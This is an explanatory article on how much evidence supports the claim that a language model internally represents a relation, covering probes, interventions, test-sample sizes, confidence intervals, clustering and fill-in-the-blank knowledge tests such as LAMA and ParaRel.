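# How much evidence shows that a language model represents a relation

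## What it means to say a language model represents a relation

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. After the words "The capital of France is", most current models continue with "Paris". Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such networks, often also claim that the model represents the relation "capital of", because some internal pattern links countries in general to their capitals. That claim is much harder to establish than the fact that the model answers correctly, and people who make it do not all mean the same thing.

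A relation is a rule that links subjects to objects. "Capital of" links the subject France to the object Paris and the subject Japan to the object Tokyo. A subject and its object form a pair. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, write such facts as triples. One of their examples, (Rome, is-capital-of, Italy), runs in the opposite direction, with the city as subject. Direction matters because a model that can produce Paris when given France may not be able to do the reverse.

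### Inside the model

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises that list in a sequence of steps called layers. A large model has dozens of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Within each layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron transforms each token's state separately and often retrieves facts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes this process as a running sum in which, apart from some rescaling, a hidden state equals the token's initial numbers plus everything the layers have added so far. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for each possible next token.

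In the example, the relevant hidden state is the one at "France". For names of several tokens, such as Burkina Faso, Hernandez and colleagues use the state at the last token. On their account, the early layers add facts about the subject to this state, so that about halfway through the layers it contains what the model needs to predict any of those facts. Later layers select the fact needed to complete the prompt.

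Researchers examine a model's hidden states in two main ways. A probe is a small model that they train to predict a property from hidden states. A probe for capitals would take the numbers at "France" and return "Paris". In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state while the model runs and check whether the answer changes as predicted. For example, replacing the state at "France" with the state from "Italy" should make the model answer "Rome".

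### Five claims

Much machine-learning writing calls any internal state of a network a representation, and in that sense every model represents everything it processes. Philosophers who have looked at the practice want more. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: the states carry information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the states can in principle get the property wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit it, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Neither offers a strict definition. Yetman holds the four conditions to be jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, while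 Harding treats the three criteria as building blocks. With no agreed line at which a model starts to represent a relation, it is more useful to state which of several claims a given piece of evidence supports:

1. Answering: the model gives the correct object when someone prompts it with the subject.
2. Decoding: a researcher can read the object from the model's hidden states.
3. Shared operation: one and the same operation yields the object for many subjects.
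4. Use: the model itself relies on that operation when it answers.
5. Specificity: the operation belongs to this relation and not to some broader one, and it survives changes of wording.

The list is ordered from weak to strong by how much each entry implies about the inside of the model. A stronger entry does not always guarantee the weaker ones. For example, it may be possible to decode a capital from a hidden state even though the model fails to produce it when asked.

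### What each claim adds, and what else could explain the evidence

Correct answers are easy to collect, but the model might have produced them from a memorised list, with one entry that joins the string "The capital of France is" to "Paris", another for Japan, and nothing that connects the two. Yetman takes memorisation and table look-up to be the main alternative to representation as an account of how language models behave. Nobody can deduce a capital, so any system that knows the capital of Chad has memorised it at some point, and the dispute is about how the fact is stored. A list of strings fails when the string changes, because the fact isn't attached to France in a way that makes it available for other questions about France. Researchers can therefore test for robustness, which Yetman defines as insensitivity to minor changes in the surrounding conditions, including conditions that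 never actually occur. A conceptual test changes the question in a way that a system with the relation should cope with, such as rephrasing it or giving the capital and asking for the country.

Decoding also shows where in the model information is available. If a probe returns "Paris" from the state at "France" in the middle layers, then the information is available there before the model has produced a word. But the probe is itself a trained model and may have learned the task on its own, a concern that *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises about larger probes in particular. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (2024) repeats a broader argument from earlier work that if every distinct input produces a distinct hidden state, then anything one can extract from the prompt, one can also extract from the hidden state. A probe large enough to memorize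 the capital of each country can therefore return "Paris" from any state that identifies France, whether or not the model represents that relation.

A probe's accuracy is therefore stronger evidence when the probe itself has to do less. Barez and colleagues recommend using the simplest probe that works, along with a control task, in which the researcher trains the same probe on random labels, such as Lima for France and Oslo for Japan. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. If selectivity is low, the real score may reflect the probe's own capacity. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because either the information is missing or the probe is too simple to extract it.

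The third claim is that a shared operation decodes the capital for different countries, rather than a separate operation for each. The operation might be a single matrix and offset, which Hernandez and colleagues call a linear relational embedding. Success on new countries is informative because capitals are arbitrary facts, and no one can infer that the capital of Peru is Lima from knowing the capitals of France and Japan. If an operation estimated from other countries produces "Lima" from the hidden state at "Peru", the model must already have placed something tied to Lima in that state, in a form that the same operation can read for other countries too.

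That inference fails when many subjects share an object, because a common answer then explains the score. Capitals are fairly safe, as hardly any two countries have the same one. "Official language of" is not. An operation that ignores its input and always returns "English" will be right for a good number of countries, which is why researchers compare their scores with a majority baseline, the score from always guessing the relation's most common object. The measure of information that Yetman and Harding both use makes the fault precise. The mutual information between two variables X and Y is

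I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X) is the average surprise at learning the value of X, and H(X | Y) is the surprise that remains for someone who already has Y. Let X be the official language and Y the output of the operation. If Y is always "English", knowing it removes no uncertainty about X, the two terms are equal, and the information is zero, however respectable the score.

Even an operation that passes these checks may describe something the model never does. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate the formation of a representation, meaning that a feature becomes decodable, from its use, meaning that the computation producing the output depends on it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, similarly notes that probes reveal a correlation between hidden states and a property but don't show whether the property plays any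 part in the model's predictions. Yetman illustrates the difference with a paper map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink available where it was printed, though a walker's route depends only on the information about the streets. In a model, the state at "France" could contain a readable "Paris" while the answer comes from somewhere else. A probe can also appear to detect a concept that the hidden states lack, because they contain another feature that correlates with it, as *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes.

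Interventions address this rival explanation, so *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends probing only as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. Under Harding's condition, performance on the task should get worse when a researcher reduces the information that the state carries about the property and leaves the state otherwise unchanged. Leaving the rest unchanged is difficult because one hidden state carries information about many properties at once. For example, replacing France's entire state with Italy's transfers Italy's language, currency and cuisine along with its capital, so an answer of "Rome" shows that the state matters but is weak evidence about the operation. Hernandez and colleagues use a more precise test, in which they invert the estimated operation to calculate what change to the state should produce a chosen object, and then check whether the model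 gives that object. If the answer stays the same after a researcher removes the information, the result is ambiguous, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues point out.

A model's errors are useful evidence. Suppose a model outputs "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, and a researcher also decodes "Sydney" from the state at "Australia". The decoded object is false but matches the model's answer, as one would expect if the model uses that state. Harding allows for such cases by requiring that a representation can misrepresent. Researchers can therefore score a decoded object for accuracy against the truth or for agreement with the model's own answer.

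In *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) arrange claims by the kind of evidence they need. Observation supports claims about association. An intervention supports the claim that changing a particular state changes the answer under the conditions tested. A fifth claim is needed because an intervention does not show that the researcher has found the only mechanism, or that the effect will appear elsewhere.

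A model that seems to represent a relation may instead represent a broader property that agrees with the relation on the pairs tested. "Capital of" and "best-known city of" give the same object for France, Japan and Egypt, so a test needs countries where they differ, such as Australia, Turkey and Brazil, to tell them apart. For the relation from city to country, the broader property is "country associated with X", which leads to France from Paris but also from Camembert or the Eiffel Tower. Similarly, a function vector, which makes a model carry out a task when researchers add it to a hidden state, might trigger the task of naming any city in the country. Barez and colleagues propose measuring specificity by dividing the size of an intervention's effect on the target behaviour by the summed sizes of its effects on the target and on a set of control behaviours. If an edit lowers accuracy on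 capitals by 60 percentage points and accuracy on currencies and languages by 30 points each, its specificity is 60/120, or 0.5. The result depends on which controls the researcher picks, and leaving out the relations most similar to the target will inflate it. They separately ask that an intervention's effect stay the same across paraphrases of the prompt, since an operation could be perfectly specific to capitals and still work only after the words "The capital of".

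### Three samples

Studies of these claims use three samples. Researchers use fitting pairs to estimate a probe, an operation or a vector. They use test pairs, which belong to the same relation, only for scoring. They use the transfer sample, which contains new relations, wordings or formats, to test whether a finding made elsewhere still holds.

Harding requires the inputs that test a probe to be disjoint from those that trained it. For a relation, the pairs must be disjoint, not just the sentences. If France appears in one sentence during training and in another during testing, the probe can succeed by recognising France. Choices made after training can also compromise the separation. A researcher who tries the operation at every layer and reports the layer with the best test score has used the test pairs to choose the layer, and needs further pairs to get an unbiased score.

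The three samples limit different errors, so extra pairs in one cannot make up for a shortage in another. The fitting pairs determine how good the estimate of the operation is. The test pairs determine how precisely its success rate within the relation is measured. The transfer sample determines how far the finding extends beyond the original setting. There are only about two hundred countries, and Hernandez and colleagues discard every pair that the model itself gets wrong, so the fitting and test pairs must come from a small supply. With 180 fitting pairs and 10 test pairs, the operation may be excellent, but its score can move only in steps of ten percentage points, and one or two lucky countries can change the conclusion. With 2 fitting pairs and 188 test pairs, the score is precise, but the operation may be poor only because two countries were too few to estimate it.

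Evidence for transfer depends on how many wordings, relations or models were tested, not just on how many pairs. A test on 190 countries with a single wording covers only one wording. Five hundred pairs from one new relation provide very little evidence about relations in general, although they reveal a good deal about that relation. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of this kind is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, feature and dataset, and that evidence for one feature does not justify the same claim about another. A result in one model may also not hold in the next. What the researcher carries over matters as much as the number of cases tested. If an operation estimated under one wording works unchanged under a second, it has transferred. If the researcher has to estimate it again from pairs in the second wording, the result is a second finding of decodability,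 and the two operations may have little in common.

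## How many test pairs a claim needs

Suppose a researcher estimates an operation for "capital of" from 8 countries, tries it on 16 others and gets the right capital for 14 of them, a score of 87.5%. A colleague tests an operation for "place of birth" on 200 people and gets 175 right, the same score. Both want to know how often their operation would succeed on pairs they did not test. The test on 200 people is better evidence than the test on 16 countries, and a confidence interval shows how much better.

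### An interval for a success rate

A method for 95% confidence intervals should produce intervals that contain the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The textbook method takes the score p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) and n is the number of test pairs. For a score of 14 out of 16 (87.5%), the standard error is 8.3 percentage points and the interval runs from 71% to 104%. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end is too high, because the formula computes the spread of the scores as if the true rate were exactly 87.5%.

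Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this by giving each candidate rate θ its own standard error. It contains every θ that satisfies

|p − θ| ≤ z√(θ(1 − θ)/n), with z = 1.96.

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in θ, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

θ = [p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.875 and n = 16, the centre is (0.875 + 0.120)/1.240 = 0.802 and the half-width is 0.163, so the interval runs from about 64% to 97%. As a check on the lower end, if the true rate were 64%, scores on 16 pairs would have a standard error of 12 points, so 87.5% would lie 1.96 standard errors above 64%. For 175 of 200 pairs, the same formula gives about 82% to 91%.

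| Correct | Tested | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 53% to 98% |
| 14 | 16 | 64% to 97% |
| 21 | 24 | 69% to 96% |
| 35 | 40 | 74% to 95% |
| 70 | 80 | 78% to 93% |
| 175 | 200 | 82% to 91% |

Halving the width takes roughly four times as many pairs.

The textbook formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results is approximately normal. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the formula on small evaluations in their position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated 80,000 evaluations of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, each with a known true accuracy, and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. Even at 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results with replacement, also fell short of 95%.

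Bowyer and colleagues recommend either Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method first assumes that every accuracy is equally likely and, after k successes in n trials, takes the middle 95% of a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution. For 14 of 16, that gives 64% to 96%, nearly the same as Wilson's interval. The exact Clopper–Pearson interval always has at least its stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary, and here it gives 62% to 98%. They decline to name a sample size above which the textbook formula is safe, because that depends on the case and the better methods are just as easy to use.

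The number of pairs needed depends on what the researcher wants to rule out. A score of 14 out of 16 is enough to show that an operation works for more than half of the countries. A score of 60% would need nearly 100 pairs to support the same claim, because with fewer pairs the confidence interval includes 50%.

These intervals are valid only if the researcher drew the test pairs at random from all the pairs the claim covers. A test on the 16 best-known countries is weak evidence about Kiribati, however narrow the interval. If the researcher first discards the pairs the model gets wrong, as Hernandez and colleagues do, the rate applies only to facts the model can produce when asked.

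### When every pair succeeds

The textbook formula fails most visibly when the score is perfect. If the operation gets all 10 countries right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to 100% alone. But an operation that fails on 10% of countries would still get 10 out of 10 about 35% of the time.

The right bound follows from the same reasoning. If the true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that 10 successes leave open at the 95% level is the one for which this chance falls to 5%:

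(1 − f)¹⁰ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

So 10 out of 10 is compatible with an operation that fails on a quarter of countries. To bring the bound down to 5%, the researcher needs 59 pairs without a failure, because 59 is the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. A single failure raises the requirement to 93 pairs. These are one-sided bounds, which suit the question of how often the operation might fail. For 10 out of 10, the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval is a little higher, at 28% by Wilson's method and 31% by the exact method.

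Bounding the failure rate at 1% in this way would take 299 straight successes, which is more than the number of countries. But the formula assumes an unlimited supply of pairs. If the claim is only about some 190 countries, each test leaves one fewer country untested, and 49 straight successes on randomly chosen countries are enough to bound the failure rate at 5%. Testing all 190 leaves no sampling error. For ordinary scores, the corresponding adjustment multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of pairs tested and N is the number that exist. Testing 150 of 190 countries cuts the standard error by more than half.

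The adjustment applies only to a claim about those countries. A researcher who treats the countries as examples of how the model handles facts in general has sampled from a much larger population and should leave the adjustment out.

### What repeated trials measure

With so few pairs available, researchers often reuse them. Hernandez and colleagues estimate each operation from 8 fitting pairs and report the average over 24 trials, each with a new random draw of the 8. This is good practice, because a single draw could score well largely because its eight countries happened to work unusually well. But readers can easily mistake the number of trials for a sample size.

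Suppose a relation has 24 usable countries, and in each trial the researcher draws 8 for fitting and tests on the other 16. After 100 trials there are 1,600 results, of which, say, 1,400 are correct. Wilson's formula then gives an interval of 86% to 89%. This is too narrow for a claim about new countries, because the trials reuse the same 24. Each country is tested about 67 times, and if the operation fails on Bolivia in one trial, it will probably fail on Bolivia in others. The evidence about new countries is closer to 21 correct out of 24, which gives an interval of 69% to 96%.

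The spread of scores between trials understates how much scores would vary across new countries. Suppose a researcher has 24 countries, fits the operation on 8 and tests it on the other 16, and the operation works for the same 21 countries whichever 8 are used for fitting. Each test set then contains between zero and three of the failing countries, so the scores range from 13 to 16 out of 16, with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. If each trial tested 16 new countries from a large supply, the standard deviation would be 8.3 points. The trials vary less because they reuse the same 24 countries. The average over 100 trials has a standard deviation of about half a point, and running more trials could make that arbitrarily small without adding a single country.

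Redrawing measures how much the result depends on the choice of fitting pairs. A researcher can measure this more cleanly by setting aside a fixed group of test countries and redrawing only from the rest. If the score on the fixed group varies between 50% and 90%, eight pairs are too few to estimate the operation reliably. If the score barely changes, the estimate is stable, but the fixed group is still the only evidence about countries outside the fitting pool.

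### Pairs that share an object

Different pairs can also provide overlapping evidence, because pairs with the same object tend to succeed or fail together. For example, a test of the relation between a city and its country might use 100 cities, 20 in each of five countries. If the operation turns the hidden state at "Osaka" into "Japan", it will probably do the same for Kyoto and Nagoya, because all three results depend largely on a direction that leads to "Japan". If the operation has no such direction, it may fail on all 20 Japanese cities.

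To see what clustering costs, let each result have variance σ², and let r be the correlation between two results in the same group. Without clustering, the variance of the average over n pairs is σ²/n. With groups of m, each result also shares a covariance of rσ² with the m − 1 others in its group, and the variance becomes

(σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)r].

The factor in brackets is the design effect, a standard tool in survey sampling. Dividing the number of pairs by it gives the equivalent number of independent pairs. For five groups of 20 with r = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 100 cities are as informative as about 9.5 independent pairs. If 80 of the 100 are correct, the ordinary Wilson interval is 71% to 87%. Using 9.5 instead of 100 in the formula, a rough correction, widens the interval to 48% to 94%.

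Adding more cities from the same five countries hardly helps. As the groups grow, the effective number of pairs approaches the number of groups divided by r, which is 10 here, and even 100 cities per country would give only 9.9. Spreading the tests over more countries raises the effective number much further. At the same correlation, 100 cities spread evenly over 20 countries are equivalent to about 33 independent pairs, and 100 cities spread evenly over 50 countries are equivalent to about 67.

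Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this arithmetic on real evaluations of models' answers. One evaluation used GSM-Symbolic, a school mathematics benchmark with many variants of each question template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and scored a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. The ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases, so it contained the true score in 99% of the draws from 100 templates but only 51% of the draws from 10.

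The correlation within templates was about 0.74. At that correlation, the simple formula predicts that concentrating the problems multiplies the standard deviation by 2.8, but the measured figure on held-out questions was 3.5. The two differed because a draw from 100 templates included a large share of the available templates, so its score varied unusually little. After Qiu corrected for the finite pool, the predicted figure was 3.49 and the measured figure was 3.52.

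Clustering can be weaker than this. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the median correlation within repositories was only 0.034. Taking 40 tasks from two repositories instead of at random raised the standard deviation from 7.1 points to 9.0. The correlation also varied between the systems that attempted the tasks, mostly from 0.007 to 0.073. A value of r estimated for one model is therefore a poor predictor of the value for another, and a researcher would have to replace the 0.5 assumed in the cities example with an estimate for the relation and model being tested.

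That estimate needs many groups. For mathematics problems, Qiu recommends a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources. With pilots of only 6 source questions, the predicted increase in spread ranged from 38% too low to 20% too high. Standard corrections that use only the evaluated data are also unreliable when there are few groups. Resampling whole templates gave intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and resampling whole repositories gave intervals that contained it 53% of the time with two repositories. In simulations, Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on clustered standard errors also missed their target coverage on small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each group its own accuracy reached the target at every sample size they tried. For a relation with five objects, the honest approach is to report each object's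 success rate separately and state that there are only five objects.

The grouping a researcher chooses may not be what causes the correlation. In the programming tasks, the correlation within repositories fell to 0.012 after Qiu accounted for how hard each task was. Test pairs for cities in one country may likewise succeed together because the cities are all famous. If so, a test that adds equally famous cities from more countries would be less independent than it looks. The same arithmetic applies to claims about relations in general, where each relation counts as a group.

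### Choosing the best of many settings

A researcher who estimates a linear relational embedding has to choose both a layer and a scale. Hernandez and colleagues found that their estimated matrix understates how far the output moves when the subject changes, so they multiply it by a constant greater than 1. They set that constant once per model, but choose the layer separately for each relation by trying the candidates and keeping the best. If the candidates are scored on the test pairs, the best score is biased upwards, sometimes by a lot.

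Suppose a researcher tries 3 scales at each of 12 layers, and all 36 settings have a true accuracy of 50%. On 16 test pairs, each setting's score has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, so some will score above 50% by luck. If the 36 scores were independent, the best would average 12.1 out of 16, or about 76%. On new countries, the winning setting would average 50%.

The inflation also makes a high score weaker evidence than it would normally be. A single setting with a true accuracy of 50% would get 14 or more out of 16 right about 0.2% of the time, but the best of 36 such independent settings would do so about 7% of the time. A researcher who reports 14 out of 16 without mentioning the search therefore makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

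Real settings are correlated because neighbouring layers have similar hidden states and tend to succeed on the same countries, so 36 settings give fewer than 36 independent chances of a high score. If any two settings had a correlation of 0.8, the best score would average roughly 62%, and if all settings gave identical results, the best score would not be inflated. More test pairs also reduce the inflation. With 200 pairs and independent settings, the best of the 36 scores would average about 57%.

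The remedy is to choose the layer and scale on a separate selection set, then score that choice once on the test pairs. The selection score will still be inflated, but researchers don't need to report it. With 24 countries, an even three-way split leaves 8 for testing, and 7 correct out of 8 gives an interval from 53% to 98%. Researchers can avoid setting countries aside for selection by choosing the layer on other relations, or by fixing a rule in advance, such as always using the layer halfway through the model. They can also rotate the countries through the three sets and average the test scores, as long as they repeat the whole search in every rotation. Rotation makes fuller use of the data, but the interval should still reflect a sample of 24 countries, because rotation adds no new ones.

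### Planning from a pilot

A researcher who wants to compare two layers, two models or two kinds of probe can run a small pilot and use the difference it shows to decide how much more data to collect. In *On the data requirements of probing*, Zhu and colleagues start from the accuracies R₁ and R₂ of the two probes in the pilot. They then look for a number of fitting samples large enough that each trained probe should come within half the difference, |R₁ − R₂|/2, of the best possible probe of its type, because the order of the two probes cannot reverse if both are that close.

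The number comes from a result in learning theory. If a probe is one of |F| possible probes, then with probability at least 1 − δ its accuracy is within

√(2 ln(2|F|/δ)/n)

of the best one in the set, where n is the number of fitting samples. Zhu and colleagues set δ to one in a hundred million. For a linear probe that reads 768 numbers, their values make n about 384 divided by the square of the pilot difference. A difference of 13 points therefore calls for some 22,000 fitting samples, and a difference half as large calls for four times as many.

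To check these recommendations, they measured statistical power, the probability that a test detects a real difference, and aimed for at least 0.8. They used McNemar's test, which compares two probes on the same items and counts only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong. In one comparison, the probes had to detect whether two words in a sentence had been swapped. One probe used the language model BERT, and the other used a copy of BERT damaged by training on scrambled text. The method recommended between 17,331 and 49,647 fitting samples, depending on the size of the pilot, but about 1,000 gave enough power with 256 test samples. Another comparison tested BERT against GloVe, an older set of fixed word vectors, on verb tense. The recommendations ranged from 158,315 to 4.6 million fitting samples, but about 16,000 were enough.

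So the method is conservative and depends heavily on the pilot. It also gives meaningless results when there is no difference to find. When a linear probe was compared with a small neural network on the swapped-words task, the pilots showed differences of about 1 or 2 points, and the formula gave a required sample size of up to 7.8 million. Zhu and colleagues could not detect a difference even with their largest dataset. They call such a comparison collapsed and advise running several pilots before trusting a very small difference.

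The theoretical guarantee is weaker than it appears because the calculation uses the wrong number of possible probes. A probe with 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, has (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible settings, but the calculation uses 2³² × 769. With the correct count, the recommended sizes would be more than 300 times larger. The support for the published numbers therefore comes from the measured power.

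None of this transfers directly to relations. Even a pilot difference of 100 percentage points, the largest possible, would call for 384 fitting samples, about twice the number of countries in the world. McNemar's test can still be used, but on small samples it detects only large differences. Suppose one layer gets 14 of 16 countries right and another gets 11, and they disagree on five countries, four in favour of the first layer and one in favour of the second. If the layers were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur 37.5% of the time. Even a split of five to nil would occur 6% of the time. At the usual 5% level, a researcher needs at least six disagreements to call one layer better, and if there are only six, all must favour that layer.

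### When the analysis itself could have gone differently

More test pairs reduce only sampling error. A second researcher with equally good reasons for choosing another layer, wording or scoring rule might still get a different result. Two recent studies measured how much findings about a model's internals change with the sample and with such choices. Both concern circuits rather than relations. A circuit is the small subset of a model's internal connections that, according to some method, carries out a given task.

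Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran a family of circuit-finding methods on resampled data. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, with three tasks: completing a sentence with the right person's name, making a verb agree with its subject, and naming a year later than a given one. For each, they built 100 datasets by sampling the original examples with replacement, found a circuit in each dataset, and compared pairs of circuits by their Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

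The average index was 0.561 for resampled datasets, which corresponds to about 72 shared connections between two circuits of 100 each. It was 0.790 for newly generated datasets and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts. Resampling the original examples changed the circuits more than fresh data did, but a resampled dataset repeats some examples and omits about 37% of them on average, so it contains less information. The three averages don't cover quite the same tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the verb prompts.

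They traced part of the instability to the examples themselves. In GPT-2 small, they computed each connection's exact effect for each input and found that the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With the fast approximations researchers normally use, the standard deviation exceeded the mean. They tentatively suggest requiring an average index of at least 0.8 under resampling before calling a circuit stable.

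Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the analysis far more widely, using GPT-2 small and the task of naming the right person. Mahale preregistered the plan and crossed seven choices, including how to disable a connection, how to score a circuit and which prompts to use, with every option taken from published code. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 52.3% produced no circuit that met the required threshold, which left 7,561. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was only 4%.

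Circuits with low overlap can still support the same conclusion, so Mahale also used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a statement about its size and which layers are responsible for the behaviour. Two analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement was that the early layers were responsible, and the next most common was that the late layers were. Much of the difference came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still differed on whether the early, middle or late layers were responsible. For random circuits of the same sizes, the figure was 38.2%, so the real circuits carry some information about location, but not much. These results all come from one small model and one task, and a replication on a second model had not yet been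 run when Mahale published.

The two studies measured different things, which may explain why they seem to conflict on how much the choice of prompt sample matters. Mahale found that fixing the sample lowered the rate of disagreement by less than a tenth of a percentage point, while Méloux and colleagues found that resampling changed circuits considerably. Swapping a quarter of a circuit's connections lowers the overlap between circuits but may leave most of the circuit in the same layers, and the effect of one choice looks small when six others vary at the same time.

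Neither study shows how much an operation for "capital of" would vary, but a researcher can borrow both procedures. One is to list the defensible layers, scales and scoring rules in advance and report the score under each. The other is to resample the countries and estimate the operation again each time. The researcher should divide the countries into fitting and test sets first and resample within each set, because sampling with replacement before the split could put France in both.

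## Testing the model's answers

The simplest test of a relation is to prompt the model with each subject and check its answer, which requires no access to hidden states. A correct answer alone supports only the weakest of the five claims, but changing the question in well-chosen ways can rule out some of the simpler explanations for it.

### Fill-in-the-blank tests

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA, one of the earliest and most widely used tests of this kind. LAMA turned facts from databases into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a fact as known if the model ranked the right word first. The largest part of the test had 34,039 facts from the public database Wikidata, covering 41 relations. Each relation had one hand-written sentence template, and every correct answer was a single token. The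 best performer was BERT-large, a 2018 model that learned by filling in hidden words, so it uses the text on both sides of a blank.

BERT-large averaged 32.3% correct across the 41 relations, against 22.0% for a majority baseline. The gap depended heavily on the type of relation. For the two relations in which each subject has its own object, such as "capital of", BERT-large scored 74.5% and the baseline 1.8%. For the 23 relations in which several subjects share an object, the scores were 34.2% and 23.9%. For the 16 in which a subject can also have several objects, they were 24.3% and 22.0%. The first two relations therefore accounted for about a third of BERT-large's average lead over the baseline.

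Petroni and colleagues argued that testing a model with one sentence per relation gives a lower bound on the facts it has learned, since another wording might reveal facts that the first misses. They also warned that BERT might have learned only which objects tend to appear near which subjects. Later work showed that the test score could be too high as well as too low.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

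In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) built a second test with the same 41 relations but made all the objects of a relation equally common. BERT-large's score fell from 30.4% on their run of LAMA to 16.5% on the new test. The mix of answers it gave barely changed. On average, it gave one of its five most frequent answers for a relation to 52% of the questions, although the five most common correct answers were right for only 8%.

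They then hid the subject too, leaving prompts such as "___ was born in ___". In more than half of the relations, the distribution of answers to these prompts had a correlation above 0.6 with the distribution of answers to the full prompts. The wording alone made some objects likely, whoever the sentence was about. This also explains some strange results from searches for better prompts. For the relation between people and the places where they worked, replacing "x used to work in y" with "x was born in y" raised the score from 11.0% to 40.3%. The places that the new prompt makes likely are closer to the mix of correct answers in LAMA, even though the prompt is about where people were born rather than where they worked.

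Some of the fall from 30.4% to 16.5% may instead have occurred because a balanced test contains more facts about rarely mentioned places. Petroni and colleagues had found that accuracy rose with the number of times the object appeared in the training text, so BERT may not have learned those facts. But if it fills such gaps with the same few objects, some of its answers on the original LAMA were correct by luck.

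A model can also guess the answer from the subject's name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, noticed that BERT-base, a smaller version of BERT, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. To measure the effect, they first deleted every question whose answer appeared in the subject's name, such as the maker of the Fiat Multipla. That removed 12% of the questions and lowered BERT-base's score from 29.2% to 22.3%. For relations about people, they also asked BERT which language, city or country each part of the name was common in, and deleted the question if the right answer was among its top three answers. The score then fell to 20.2%.

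The questions left after the deletions may have been harder, but that explains little of the original fall in BERT-base's score. When Poerner and colleagues replaced each spelled-out name with a vector for the person or thing, computed from Wikipedia's text and links, BERT-base scored 29.1% on the full test and 28.2% after the deletions. A test of the relation from capital to country would need the same filter, because "Mexico City" and "Kuwait City" contain their answers.

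These scores come from small, old models and don't show how much knowledge current models contain. Any model could still use either shortcut, and a researcher can check for both by hiding the subject and by removing names that contain clues.

### Rephrasing the question

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a model gives the same answer when a prompt is reworded. A model that fills the blank in "Homeland originally aired on ___" with "Showtime" should do the same for "Homeland premiered on ___". Their test, ParaRel, has 328 wordings for 38 relations. They measured consistency on the 31 relations that allow only one correct answer, because two different answers about a country's neighbours can both be true. *The Effect of Scaling, Retrieval Augmentation and Form on the Factual Consistency* (2023) uses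 a revised version of the test with the same restriction.

Consistency is the share of pairs of wordings that produce the same answer. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France in nine wordings and answers "Paris" to six and "Lyon" to three. The nine wordings form 36 pairs. Both answers are "Paris" in 15 pairs and "Lyon" in 3, so the consistency is 18/36, or 50%, although two-thirds of the answers are correct.

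BERT-large's average consistency was 61.1%, with a standard deviation of 23 points between relations. The model could choose only among each relation's own objects, which made the task easier. It got 48.1% of the facts right with LAMA's original wording, 65.7% with at least one wording, and 29.5% with every wording. The single-wording score that Petroni and colleagues treated as a lower bound is thus well above what the model can do reliably.

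A model can answer consistently without representing the relation. The majority baseline is 100% consistent, and it was right under every wording for 23.1% of the facts, compared with 16.4% for the language model RoBERTa-base. Consistency is therefore informative only alongside accuracy. The two were somewhat related in BERT-large, which was 65.2% consistent on facts it got right under at least one wording and 48.1% consistent on the rest.

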